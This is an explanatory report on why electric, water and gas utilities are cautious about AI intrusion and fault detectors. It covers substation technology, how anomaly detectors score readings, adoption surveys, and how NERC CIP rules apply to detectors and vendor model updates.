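# Why Grid and Utility Operators Are Cautious About AI for Cybersecurity

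## What grid and utility operators protect, and how AI detectors work

Electric grids, water systems and gas networks depend on computers that switch circuits, open valves and shut machines down. Operators, the companies that own or run this infrastructure, have to monitor those computers and the machinery they control for break-ins and breakdowns. Vendors now sell AI detectors for both purposes. These are models trained on data to flag likely intrusions or equipment failures. Many operators have adopted them slowly or only in limited roles. Their reasons are easier to understand with some knowledge of what a substation contains and what a detector computes, and office computing is a poor guide to both.

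### One substation, from the sensors up

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, controllers and sensors that monitor and move physical equipment, unlike office IT, which handles email and billing. A substation, the fenced yard where a utility changes voltage and switches lines in and out, has most of these components. Sensors measure current, voltage and the temperature of the transformer oil. Protective relays, which are small dedicated computers, read those measurements and trip a circuit breaker when a line faults. A remote terminal unit gathers the readings and sends them by fibre, radio or leased line to a control centre, where a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system stores and displays them. Control-room staff can send commands back, for instance to open a breaker fifty miles away.

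Much of the grid's equipment runs without operators' involvement. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the federal standards agency, relays and similar devices usually carry enough local programming to act without instruction from the control centre. Some control loops repeat every few milliseconds, far too fast for a person to take part. The guide is the main US reference on the subject, and NIST opened it for revision in January 2026 with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

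Engineers sort all this into levels using the Purdue model, which puts the machinery at the bottom and the business network at the top. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, used the model in joint guidance with agencies from five other countries to show where AI tends to appear.

| Purdue level | In a substation and its utility | AI uses listed by CISA and ASD's ACSC |
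|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, breakers | Source of training data |
| 1: local controllers | Relays, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | The historian, a database of past readings | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to staff |
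| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Language models, AI agents, joint analysis of OT and IT data |

The level matters because it determines where a detector gets its data. A detector that reads a copy of the historian can run outside the control network. The agencies prefer this arrangement, in which the OT side pushes data out and nothing outside keeps a standing connection in. A detector that inspects messages between relays has to tap the network those relays depend on.

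### Why the equipment stays in place and stays on

An office security team mostly guards data. In operational technology (OT), NIST puts human safety first and protection of the physical process next, and adds that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." A stolen voltage reading is usually a nuisance, but a breaker that opens at the wrong moment can black out a district, and one that fails to open can destroy a transformer. Failures also spread, even without an attacker. NIST describes a case in which a microwave link in the supervisory system fails, a large generator goes offline because it can't be monitored, a substation loses power, and the imbalance grows into a blackout that affects refineries and water treatment.

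Standard office IT fixes often don't suit grid equipment. A relay can't protect its line while it reboots, so restarting it to fix a problem is usually not an option. Operators schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the operator have to test a software update before anyone installs it. Operators of the North American high-voltage grid also have to meet NERC CIP, the mandatory cybersecurity standards there. NIST notes that some OT vendors withdraw support if the operator installs third-party software without their agreement, and this would include an AI detector from another company.

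OT components also last longer than office IT, commonly 10 to 15 years against three to five, according to NIST. *SoK: Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023), a review of 609 papers, puts the upper end at 30 years. Large transformers can be older still. A 2014 US Energy Department estimate, which Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet* traces to its origin, gives an average age of 38 to 40 years for transmission-class units only. A transformer's age has little bearing on hacking, since it is mostly steel, copper and oil, and the computers are the relays around it. But utilities have a similar economic reason to keep old relays. *Balancing Substation Design Service Life to Meet Changing Service Conditions* (Gardner, Bettler and colleagues, 2022), by engineers at two utilities and a relay manufacturer, says utilities do not want to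 spend scarce resources replacing relays in perfectly good condition.

So old devices stay in service, and many lack the computing power for encryption. Newer devices can also be vulnerable by design. In modern digital substations, relays send trip signals in a message format called GOOSE. Moore (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks*, explains that these messages must arrive within 4 milliseconds, so the format skips the ordinary network layers, and that it has no built-in authentication because its designers assumed an isolated network. Any device on the same network segment can therefore forge a message that opens a breaker.

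Detection is practical because a device can monitor traffic without changing anything in the relays. Lamberts and colleagues warn that blocking suspicious traffic in an industrial network, however, may do more harm than the suspected attack. Parsons, in *ICS/OT Cybersecurity & AI*, a practitioner's guide from the training organisation SANS, also advises against automatic blocking, with or without AI, because false alarms would then interrupt real operations.

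### Three jobs under one name

"AI for grid security" covers at least three different jobs, and a product that does one of them well may be useless for another.

Some detectors monitor which devices on a network exchange messages, how often, and with what commands. Parsons gives the example of an engineering workstation that starts an abnormal exchange with production controllers, which could mean somebody is altering their logic. Other detectors check whether the physical process readings are consistent with each other. These can catch the effects of an attack no matter how the attacker got in, but they also catch broken sensors. Lamberts and colleagues exclude faults from their review because faults come from wear and mistakes, not attackers. A utility cannot separate the two so easily, since a stuck sensor and a falsified one may produce identical readings.

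Predicting equipment failure is slower work that relies on trends, such as turbine vibration that gradually increases as a bearing wears, or a transformer that runs warmer than its load explains. CISA and ASD's ACSC include a fictional business case for a generator in which the goal is 30 days' warning. The risk they identify from a wrong prediction is replacing a part too early, which is a far milder mistake than a needless trip.

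A small experiment shows how little the first two jobs overlap. *Poster: Towards Selecting Threat Appropriate Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lenz, Weidmann and Henze, 2026) scores four detectors on how well they recognised each type of recorded attack against a water-distribution testbed, with higher scores better. A detector that relies on the regular timing of network packets scored 0.87 on denial-of-service attacks, which flood the network, and 0.12 on attacks that cut off the staff's view of the plant. A detector that relies on relationships among process readings scored 0.55 and 0.77. Over the whole dataset, the timing detector scored 0.20 and the process detector 0.62, so the overall scores alone would hide the timing detector's strength on denial-of-service attacks. The test covers only three attack scenarios on one testbed, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The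 pattern is expected, though, because a denial-of-service attack can disrupt the network without changing the flow of water.

### Signatures, equations and learned models

The oldest way to detect an intrusion is to look for signatures, which are stored descriptions of known attacks. The matching signature explains each alert, but attacks nobody has catalogued get through. Some learned models share that weakness. A classifier trained on examples labelled "normal" and "attack" tends to recognise the attacks it has had examples of, and somebody has to record those attacks first, which few utilities would do on a live grid.

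Detectors can also check readings against physical laws. Currents flowing into a junction must equal currents flowing out, so a set of readings that breaks this rule is wrong, whatever the cause. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, note that such checks suit electric grids in particular and make diagnosis easier, but require a thorough understanding of the system. Detectors can also use less strict rules about how a plant operates. Lamberts and colleagues describe one for a water tank, in which the level must be below the maximum if the inlet valve is open. Software can find such rules automatically in records of normal operation.

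The third family, which most of the argument about AI detectors concerns, is anomaly detection with a model that learns from normal data and flags departures from it. It needs no catalogue of attacks and no equations. Fung and colleagues justify it by assuming that operators lack strong knowledge of their own system. That assumption seems more realistic for a small water plant than for a transmission company with many power engineers, so on the grid, physics calculations are a serious alternative to a learned model. The two can also work together. *Machine Learning Assisted Bad Data Detection for High-throughput Substation Communication* (2023) describes ResiGate, a prototype in which a learned model discards the plainly normal data and a physics calculation examines the small remainder.

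Moore compared detectors trained on attacks with detectors trained only on normal traffic, using simulated GOOSE messages. The measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with missed attacks and false alarms. A classifier trained on labelled attacks reached 0.95. The best model trained only on normal traffic, which reads messages in sequence, reached 0.87. Every model did worse on data from a different testbed, and the classifier held up much less well than the sequence models. The classifier was also slower, at 21.8 milliseconds per decision against about 1.1, although Moore suspects the software library inflated the first figure. The 4-millisecond limit applies only to a detector that sits in the path of the messages, not to one that monitors them from outside it.

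### A learned detector, step by step

A hypothetical electric utility with 40 substations runs one detector per substation, and each detector scores that substation's readings once a minute. That makes 1,440 scores a day per substation and 57,600 for the company.

Before any scoring, engineers gather some months of readings from a period they believe was normal. If a sensor was already faulty, its errors become part of normal. They rescale each sensor's readings by their average and spread, so that volts and degrees are comparable. Then they train a neural network to take in all the readings for one minute and reproduce them. In a common design, the autoencoder, the readings pass through a narrow middle layer, so the network cannot simply copy them and has to rely on regularities, such as oil temperature following load. Moore's plain autoencoder narrows from 128 units to 64 to 32 and widens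 again. Fung and colleagues describe a variant that predicts the next set of readings from the previous few. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) uses the same variant for water plants. The later steps are identical for both designs.

Each minute, the detector compares the actual readings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with the network's reconstruction $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_n$ and adds up the squared differences:

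$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

If $s$ is greater than a threshold $\tau$, the detector raises an alarm. That is the whole decision.

In a made-up example, a substation has three readings, already rescaled. In an ordinary minute the load is 1.2, the oil temperature 0.9 and the voltage 0.1. The network returns 1.1, 1.0 and 0.1, so $s$ = 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.02. In another minute the load and voltage are the same but the oil temperature is −1.8, which means the oil is cold under a heavy load. Nothing in the training data looked like that, and the network reproduces it poorly, returning 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1. This gives $s$ = 0.36 + 2.25 + 0 = 2.61, which is above a threshold of 0.5, so the alarm goes off.

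Someone has to choose the threshold $\tau$, which is 0.5 here. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), which concerns failing equipment, sets it at the average error on healthy data plus a multiple of the standard deviation, with 2.5 as an example. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Energy Communities* (2025) uses the 95th percentile of the training error, so one training sample in twenty scores above the threshold. Moore chooses the value with the widest gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate (the share of normal moments wrongly flagged) on data held back from training. Moore's method needs labelled attacks in the held-back data, even though the model trains on none, and a working substation rarely has any. With all three methods, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed events, and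 the choice needs care because the detector produces 57,600 scores a day.

Normal network behavior can also change after a detector is trained. Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, simulated one control network over a cable and over a disturbed wireless link. On one connection, the average gap between packets stayed at about 46 milliseconds, but its standard deviation rose from 0.37 over the cable to 1.47 over the wireless link. A detector that relies on packet timing cannot tell whether a bad radio channel or an attacker caused such a change.

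### Why the output is a score and not a reason

The cold oil reading in the earlier example has several possible explanations. The temperature probe may have failed, or an intruder may be feeding in a false temperature to hide an overheating transformer. The load reading may be the false one, and the transformer is cool because it is carrying little load. Or nothing may be wrong, because staff have just put load on a transformer that stood idle overnight and the oil takes hours to warm up. All four produce the same three readings, and therefore the same 2.61, but they call for quite different responses.

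The engineers could keep some of the information lost in the sum by printing the three terms separately, and 2.25 against 0.36 does point toward the temperature. But the network rebuilds each reading from all of them together, so the load also has an error, even though nothing is wrong with the load reading in three of the four stories. With hundreds of readings, this spreading of errors gets worse. Fung and colleagues observe that most proposed detectors report only whether the system as a whole is normal, while staff need to know the cause in order to respond. Attribution methods try to identify the cause by dividing responsibility for an alarm among the model's inputs.

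### Where language models fit

A reconstruction detector turns numbers into a single score, and the same readings always give the same score. Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT instead generate text from text, usually with some deliberate randomness, so the same question can get different answers. A language model readily produces a reason for an alarm, but the reason may be invented, and fluent wording makes that harder to notice. CISA and ASD's ACSC place predictive models at Levels 0 to 3 and language models typically on the business networks above, perhaps working on data exported from OT.

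*Detecting Zero-Day Attacks in Digital Substations via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a method that gives a model a few network packets labelled normal or attack and has it label the next one, with the aim of catching attacks nobody has recorded. Lenz, Raab and colleagues tested a language model as a detector on data from a water-treatment testbed. Their computer, with 96 gigabytes of graphics memory, could not monitor the whole plant at once. On single subprocesses the model raised alerts almost constantly, except on one with unusually steady readings, and the researchers could not work out why it raised any of them. The limits of one machine are weak evidence about the largest models that AI companies host, but better evidence about what a utility could run on its own premises, where many utilities would prefer to keep control data.

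The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They allow for assistants that help schedule maintenance or automate routine tasks, and an operator can buy such an assistant without giving any AI model access to its relays.

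## Checking how cautious operators are, and the reasons they give

An operator can use AI throughout its offices and still keep it away from its relays, so a single figure for "AI adoption" is a poor measure of caution. Such figures can also differ widely. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a press release from a company that sells OT monitoring, reports that 7.9% of respondents have deployed AI for several OT security functions. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) reports that 62% of utilities are "actively deploying AI at scale."

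Both can be right, because "using AI" can mean different things at a utility. A company may use no AI, use it only in office IT, let a model read OT data and raise alarms, or let software act on the network or the plant. Surveys often merge these cases, but the evidence of caution is strong for some and almost absent for others.

### Office AI, with and without permission

The best evidence on office use comes from Australia. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), a study for CSIRO, the national research agency, draws on interviews with 32 people at 27 organisations: ten in energy, ten in water and sewerage, and seven in communications. The 45- to 60-minute interviews ran from December 2025 to April 2026. Most interviewees were executives, senior managers or heads of digital and data work. One had a security and risk role, and none worked in a control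 room.

The paper describes formal adoption of frontier AI, meaning large language models and the agents built on them, as "inherently cautious and tightly controlled." It gives this as background, citing government guidance, and the interviews were not designed to test it. The description also does not cover the detectors that monitor substations, so it is weak support for the idea that operators are wary of AI detectors in particular.

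In the interviews, managers at 26 of the 27 organisations reported that employees used public AI tools without permission, which the researchers call shadow AI. One manager estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" did so. The remaining organisation had blocked unapproved tools early on. Staff mostly used the tools to draft and summarise documents, look up regulations and write code. Some uploaded engineering drawings and regulatory submissions to services like ChatGPT, and at one organisation, software that monitors data leaving the company raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month.

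Nobody reported unsanctioned AI agents or any use in safety-critical systems. These are managers' accounts, though, and they can't include what managers never noticed.

Official policy in the offices was not especially strict either. Many of the organisations had rolled out Microsoft Copilot, partly to draw staff away from public tools. Several managers complained that vendors switched on AI features in software the company had already approved, so a utility can acquire AI without anybody deciding to. Very few utilities are therefore entirely without AI, and a manager who ticks "No AI at all" on a survey is probably describing company policy rather than actual use.

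*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) had already found the same split between office and plant. It reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in June 2024, with funding from Microsoft, for officials, researchers and people from five sectors, including energy and water. Before the workshop, CSET's researchers reviewed federal reports on AI in infrastructure and found no explicit example of generative AI in OT. They found limited use of older kinds of AI there, partly because operators feared causing errors in critical equipment.

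### AI that reads OT data, and AI that acts

The 7.9% figure comes from a survey by the analyst firm Takepoint Research. Nozomi sponsored the survey with another security vendor, BlastWave, and the trade outlet Industrial Cyber. The figure excludes any company that runs only one AI detector, however well established that detector is. The same release also gives a figure of 87.7%, which includes companies that are only planning to use AI.

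A more useful number lies between the two. Takepoint Research's *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026), the questionnaire itself, includes the question "Which OT cybersecurity functions is your organization currently applying AI to?" Respondents could choose more than one answer. The most common was threat detection and alerting, at 33.8%, followed by network monitoring and anomaly detection, at 31.5%. Both need only read access. So perhaps a third of respondents used some form of AI to monitor OT, although some may have been counting pilots. Nozomi doesn't state how many people answered or how many of them worked for utilities.

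Far fewer let AI act. Only 5.0% had agentic AI in production for an OT security function, and another 16.2% were running a pilot or proof of concept. The 5.0% likely overstates how many let AI control equipment, because Takepoint defined agentic AI as AI that can "take actions without step-by-step human instruction." That could include software that files repair tickets as well as software that operates breakers.

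Utilities let software act in some areas outside security. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory review of use cases, describes a system at Entergy Louisiana that uses smart-meter data to predict which neighbourhood transformers are about to fail. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages, in part by rerouting power automatically. However, the review describes the industry as cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation.

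The review also helps explain why adoption is hard to count. A utility can build its own model, buy one, buy a tool that contains one, or install a device that runs AI, such as a smart meter. Large utilities can test several products, while small ones tend to buy finished tools. A small utility whose network monitor contains a learned model may honestly answer that it doesn't use AI.

Cisco's 62% measures AI adoption in industrial operations generally, so it is weak evidence about detectors. Cisco and the research firm Sapio surveyed just over 175 decision-makers at utilities with revenues above $100 million, and asked for each company's "current stage of AI adoption in industrial operations." The 62% combines "broad deployment across multiple sites" (45%) with "mature, scaled deployment" (17%). The other two published answers were early deployment and piloting. The four add up to 100%, so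 either the survey had no option for companies without AI or no such company took part. A separate question listed seven current uses of AI, including process automation, predictive maintenance and robotics, but not intrusion detection.

Most respondents also worked outside grid operations. Forty per cent worked in IT and 2% in OT. Half came from renewable or energy-transition businesses, 18% (roughly 30 people) from transmission and distribution, and 3% (about five) from water and wastewater.

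Both surveys lack a baseline, so it is easy to mistake slow adoption of security tools in general for caution about AI. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports a SANS survey of 330 professionals, a fifth of them in energy, with sponsorship from the backup and security vendor Acronis. Only 49% had any detection designed for OT, with or without AI, and just 10% reported full detection coverage at Purdue Level 2, where the SCADA screens are. A company with no intrusion detection in its substations hasn't yet reached the point of deciding whether to use an AI detector.

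SANS also asked which technologies respondents had newly deployed or expanded in the past year, but the AI option combined "anomaly detection or predictive maintenance." A utility that bought a vibration monitor for its turbines would choose the same option as one that bought an intrusion detector.

### The reasons, in order

Cisco asked utilities to name the biggest obstacles to adopting AI and published nine answers. "Cybersecurity concerns" came first at 41%, followed by "technology integration challenges" at 39%. The table covers the six reasons that come up most in arguments about AI in utilities, in the order Cisco's respondents put them.

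| Reason | Share of utilities in Cisco's survey | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy equipment | 32% | 46% in Christopher's survey blamed it for gaps in remote-access security |
| Skills | 31% | A barrier in almost every sector at the workshop, according to Crichton and colleagues |
| Data | 29% (data silos) | Old or custom-built OT at small utilities often yields little usable data, according to Crichton and colleagues |
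| Regulation | 24% (compliance) | 61% in Christopher's survey called it a reason to deploy security technology |
| Cost | 22% (budget) | A manager told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that the cost of an approved AI tool was "the issue" |
| Explainability | Not among the published answers | Workshop participants saw it as an obstacle to testing, according to Crichton and colleagues |

Legacy equipment, skills and data, the top three, are effectively tied, because with about 175 respondents each percentage would be uncertain by roughly seven points either way even if Cisco had sampled at random. Regulation and cost are probably slightly lower.

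Other surveys mostly report the same leading reasons. Industrial Cyber's *SME Questionnaire Form*, a brief for an article on Takepoint's findings, lists legacy systems, patchy data, understaffing and immature vendors, and concludes: "The obstacle isn't reluctance, but architecture." In PwC's *Global Digital Trust Insights*, 816 leaders of industrial companies ranked shortages of knowledge and skills as their top barriers to AI for cyber defence, but the companies were mainly manufacturers. SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), which announces a survey sponsored by the security vendor OPSWAT, mentions data quality and the risk of disrupting operations.

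Explainability, meaning how far a person can be told why the model gave a particular output, is prominent in research on AI detectors but almost missing from these surveys. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric, 2026) draws on interviews with six practitioners and 14 survey responses from banks and consultancies. Eight of the 14 respondents said they seldom used AI for threat intelligence because of concerns about interpretability and assurance. Eight responses from another industry can't establish where explainability ranks for utilities, but its absence from Cisco's list doesn't show that it is unimportant to them. A utility engineer who doesn't trust unexplained alarms had no obvious option to choose in Cisco's survey, and might well have picked "unclear ROI" or "integration" instead.

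### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

Most of the people who told Cisco what obstacles they faced had already deployed AI widely, so their answers are largely complaints from adopters. For example, 39% of all the utilities named integration as an obstacle, compared with 47% of the most mature adopters. Companies seem to discover this problem by deploying AI, so it does little to explain why others haven't started.

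Sponsors' interests also affect the results, and not always in the same direction. Cisco sells industrial networks, and its report concludes that network readiness now determines whether AI succeeds. The report also ranks Cisco as the vendor respondents trust most for AI-ready networks. High adoption suits Cisco's message because it means customers need better networks now. Nozomi, which sells AI-based monitoring, benefits more from a wide gap between interest and deployment. Takepoint promised "No vendor agenda" on its form, although two vendors sponsored the survey. The form was voluntary and offered early access to the findings, so it probably attracted people already interested in AI. These problems don't make the numbers false, but the numbers are somewhat more reliable for comparing answers within one survey than for estimating how many companies do something.

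"Cybersecurity concerns" were the top obstacle in Cisco's survey, yet 87% of respondents expected AI to improve their cybersecurity. The two answers are consistent if respondents are worried about the connections that AI needs, and Cisco's follow-up question was about threats "when increasing connectivity to enable AI." A detector that reads a one-way copy of plant data avoids much of that risk, while a cloud service with a permanent link into the control network does not. Respondents who chose this obstacle may therefore be objecting to one way of installing AI.

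Regulation is harder to interpret. Some of what people call regulation is about when money becomes available, not rules against AI. One Australian manager told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that with four-year regulatory cycles, a company that fails to anticipate an investment early can miss its chance to make it. Stewart and colleagues point out that the US electric sector has no widespread regulation of AI use. In Christopher's survey, regulated facilities were ahead of others in every category of technology deployment, including the one that includes AI. Those facilities may just be larger and richer, so this doesn't prove that regulation speeds adoption, but it is some evidence against the view that regulation is what holds AI back.

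On the other side, Stewart and colleagues observe that many smaller utilities, which face lighter regulation, moved quickly to cloud services, and they suspect the same is true of AI. Crichton and colleagues describe how rules that don't mention AI could still slow its adoption. Infrastructure companies are used to requirements that they either meet or fail, but a model's output is probabilistic, and a manager can't easily certify that a system will *always* do something when it does it 99% of the time. A manager in that position might give "compliance" as the reason for caution, though the underlying difficulty is proving how the system behaves.

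Cost is probably understated. Only 22% of the utilities Cisco surveyed named budget, but the list has separate entries for replacing old equipment, hiring specialists and cleaning up data, which all cost money. When SANS asked what was preventing full remote-access security, which needs no AI, the top answer, at 60%, was a lack of internal resources, which SANS defined as time, budget and personnel together. Companies that struggle to pay for and staff ordinary controls are likely to struggle with AI detectors for the same reasons.

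Some obstacles are awkward to admit in a survey. Participants at the CSET workshop described confusion over which executive should own the risk from AI, and one called it a "hot potato" passed around top management. In Cisco's survey, 43% of utilities cited divided ownership between IT and OT as a major challenge for AI. A detector for substations needs network access from one department and plant data from another, and somebody has to accept the blame if it goes wrong. A project can stall because nobody will, while everyone involved truthfully reports that the equipment is old and the budget is tight.

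## Fitting an AI detector into mandatory grid security rules

Utility managers who blame "compliance" for a stalled AI project do not always have a specific rule in mind. This section applies the rules to one detector, in the order a compliance team would, to show where the rules themselves are the obstacle. It again uses the example of the hypothetical utility with 40 substations.

The main rules are the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, known as NERC CIP. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, drafts them with the industry, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator, approves them and can order changes. They have been mandatory since 2008, and none contains a requirement written for AI. They cover the bulk grid, broadly equipment at 100 kilovolts and above. They do not apply to water companies, gas networks or most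 of the local wiring that brings power to homes.

### Whether the rules cover the detector

Under CIP-002, a utility classifies control systems as high, medium or low impact if their loss or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. For many transmission substations, a point total separates medium from low. Each line at 200 to 299 kilovolts counts for 700 points and each line at 300 to 499 kilovolts for 1,300. A substation that connects to at least three others is medium impact if its total exceeds 3,000. Three 345-kilovolt lines total 3,900 points, which is medium, while four 230-kilovolt lines total 2,800, which is low.

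Suppose six of the utility's 40 substations are medium impact. Most of the duties described below apply only to those six. The other 34 are either outside the rules or low impact. Low-impact substations have fewer duties, which FERC (2026) strengthened in March by approving a new version of CIP-003.

The utility also has to classify the detector itself. A detector that can only raise an alarm does not meet the 15-minute test, because the relays keep working when it fails. Software that could open a breaker would meet it. But the standards also cover supporting equipment. A computer that monitors electronic access to the protected network is an "electronic access control or monitoring system", and most other computers connected inside that network are "protected cyber assets". Many of the rules for the relays also apply to both. NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2025-02 Internal Network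 Security Monitoring Standard Revision* (2025), a non-binding explanation from the team that drafted the network-monitoring standard, leaves this classification to the utility's existing process. It also allows for a monitoring system that only has to meet the rules on protecting information.

The amount of compliance work depends heavily on where the detector runs. One that inspects messages between relays from inside the perimeter will probably fall under the full set of supporting duties. There is a good case for giving the oil-temperature detector the lightest treatment if it runs outside the control network on a copy of the historian's data. CISA and its Australian counterpart prefer that layout for security reasons, and it also reduces paperwork.

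Letting an AI detector control equipment could raise the impact rating of systems at more than one company. FERC's 2026 audits found cases where an affiliate or contractor controlled generation for several companies from one place. Together the plants met the medium-impact criteria, but each company had rated its own systems low. *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, an article by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities on compliance, argues that an AI update could cause the same problem if it lets a tool control equipment across sites and organisations. FERC did not attribute the mistakes to AI, and a detector that only raises alarms would not cause them.

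### Who and what may have access

CIP-004-7 governs access to the covered systems and to sensitive information about them. A utility has to authorise access based on need, review it periodically and remove it promptly when someone leaves. Anyone with electronic access, including a vendor's support engineers if they can log in to a covered detector, also needs training and a background check.

The standard was written with people in mind and is awkward to apply to software. A detector runs under a service account, which doesn't end when an employee leaves and may keep the same password for years. An assistant that works through an employee's account can open anything that employee can. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* lists questions that follow from this, such as where an AI agent might inherit a user's privileges or escalate them.

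In October 2026 FERC staff published lessons from that year's audits of several companies, including one lesson on what they called "super intelligence" tools. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, staff found these tools increasingly embedded in protected network environments. Companies generally had them under control but varied in how they handled the tools' access. Staff tied the lesson to CIP-004-7's requirements on granting, reviewing and revoking access.

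The staff report's examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The risks of these general assistants differ from a detector's because an assistant works with whatever its user can reach, while a detector reads a fixed feed of data. The report creates no new requirements. It is good evidence that auditors consider the existing access rules applicable to AI, but it contains almost nothing about how they would treat an anomaly detector. The environments FERC audits also include access-control systems outside the plant network, so the assistants were not necessarily used near relays.

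### Where the data may go

CIP-011 requires a utility to identify and protect information that an attacker could use against its covered systems. Unlike a day of oil temperatures, which would rarely qualify, a recording of substation network traffic probably would, because it reveals device addresses and which devices exchange commands. Network detectors train on this traffic data.

Utilities are allowed to store protected information in the cloud. Under CIP-004-7, a person has access only if they can both obtain the information and use it, so a cloud company's employee who can copy an encrypted file but lacks the key has no access. This rule works well for storage but badly for AI, because a hosted model normally has to process the data unencrypted to score it. If the vendor's staff can also read the unencrypted data, the utility has to authorise them, review their access and revoke it when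 they leave, even though it doesn't control the vendor's staffing.

Running the model on the utility's own computers avoids most of this, but the utility must buy the hardware and have somebody maintain it. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) notes that FERC's previous round of audits found companies using cloud services without compliance checks or proper oversight.

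### What the vendor must show

If the detector counts as an access-monitoring system for a medium-impact substation, CIP-013, the supply chain standard, also applies to the purchase. The utility must have a plan that covers, among other things, how vendors will report security incidents and known vulnerabilities, and how staff will control vendors' remote access and verify that software is genuine and unaltered.

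CIP-013 places duties on the utility, not the vendor, and it does not cover contract terms or whether the vendor meets them. It also does not require any information about the model's training data, error rates or retraining schedule. A utility should ask for this information, but a vendor can refuse without breaking any rule, and small utilities have little leverage to insist.

The requirements covered so far add costs but do not prohibit the detector. A utility can meet them with ordinary compliance work if it keeps the model on its own premises and uses it only to raise alarms. The rules fit much less well once the vendor changes the model.

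### What happens when the vendor updates the model

CIP-010 covers changes to covered systems. CIP-010-4, the version that FERC's auditors cite, requires the utility to record a baseline of each system's operating system or firmware, commercial or open-source software, custom software, open network ports and security patches. A change to any of these triggers a formal process.

In the earlier cold-oil example, the load was 1.2, the oil temperature −1.8 and the voltage 0.1, which gave a score of 2.61 against a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the vendor now retrains the model on a winter of data, in which many transformers that stood idle overnight took on load while their oil was still cold. The new network has learned that pattern and returns 1.1, −1.5 and 0.1. The score becomes

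$$s = (1.2-1.1)^2 + (-1.8+1.5)^2 + (0.1-0.1)^2 = 0.01 + 0.09 + 0 = 0.10$$

and there is no alarm. The table shows what the compliance team might have on file.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Version 9.2 | Version 9.2 |
| Commercial software | Detector 4.1 | Detector 4.1 |
| Custom software | None | None |
| Open network ports | 443 | 443 |
| Security patches | October set | October set |
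| Score for the cold-oil minute (outside the baseline) | 2.61, alarm | 0.10, no alarm |

The new behaviour may well be an improvement, since it stops false alarms on cold mornings. But it also stops the alarm when an intruder feeds in a low temperature to hide an overheating transformer, because that attack produces the same three readings. Somebody at the utility ought to decide whether avoiding the false alarms is worth missing that attack, but they couldn't tell from the recorded baseline that there was a decision to make.

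This can happen in two ways. If the vendor hosts the model, nothing on the utility's computers changes. If the model runs on site, the vendor may deliver new weights (the learned numbers inside the network) or a new threshold as a data file, much as antivirus companies deliver new signatures, and leave the software's version number unchanged. Ampyx Cyber, which sells advice on such problems, has made the same point about vendors' model updates in general, but the point also follows from the five items alone. For on-site models, a careful utility could close part of the gap by listing the weights file as software with its own version number.

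When a vendor ships a visible update, such as version 4.2, the utility has to authorise the change, work out beforehand which security controls it could affect (such as firewall rules, passwords and logging), verify those controls afterwards and update the baseline within 30 days. None of these steps tests whether the detector still catches attacks, so an update could pass every check even if it left the detector unable to catch them.

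Utilities can add the missing step themselves. Ampyx Cyber suggests that the record for a new model version include the model's identifier, release notes, validation results and the decision on whether to roll back. The utility could also keep a fixed set of recorded minutes, including the cold-oil one, and run the detector on them after every update to see which alarms appear or disappear. CIP-007 offers a partial precedent because it already requires a process for testing and installing new signatures where a utility relies on them to catch malicious code.

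The simplest contract term is a ban on any update that the utility has not approved. This limits the paperwork, but a frozen model loses accuracy as the plant changes. A utility that updates monthly has to repeat the validation twelve times a year, and the engineers who do that work are scarce, according to the surveys.

### How the rules work in practice

The text of a standard doesn't fully show how much trouble it causes. The best evidence on that comes from Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, in *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*, presented at a computer security conference in October 2025. They interviewed 22 US professionals for about an hour each between May and July 2024. The participants had worked with NERC CIP for 15 years on average, as utility staff, consultants, auditors or drafters of the standards, and many had held several of these roles. All 22 valued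 the standards as a baseline for security.

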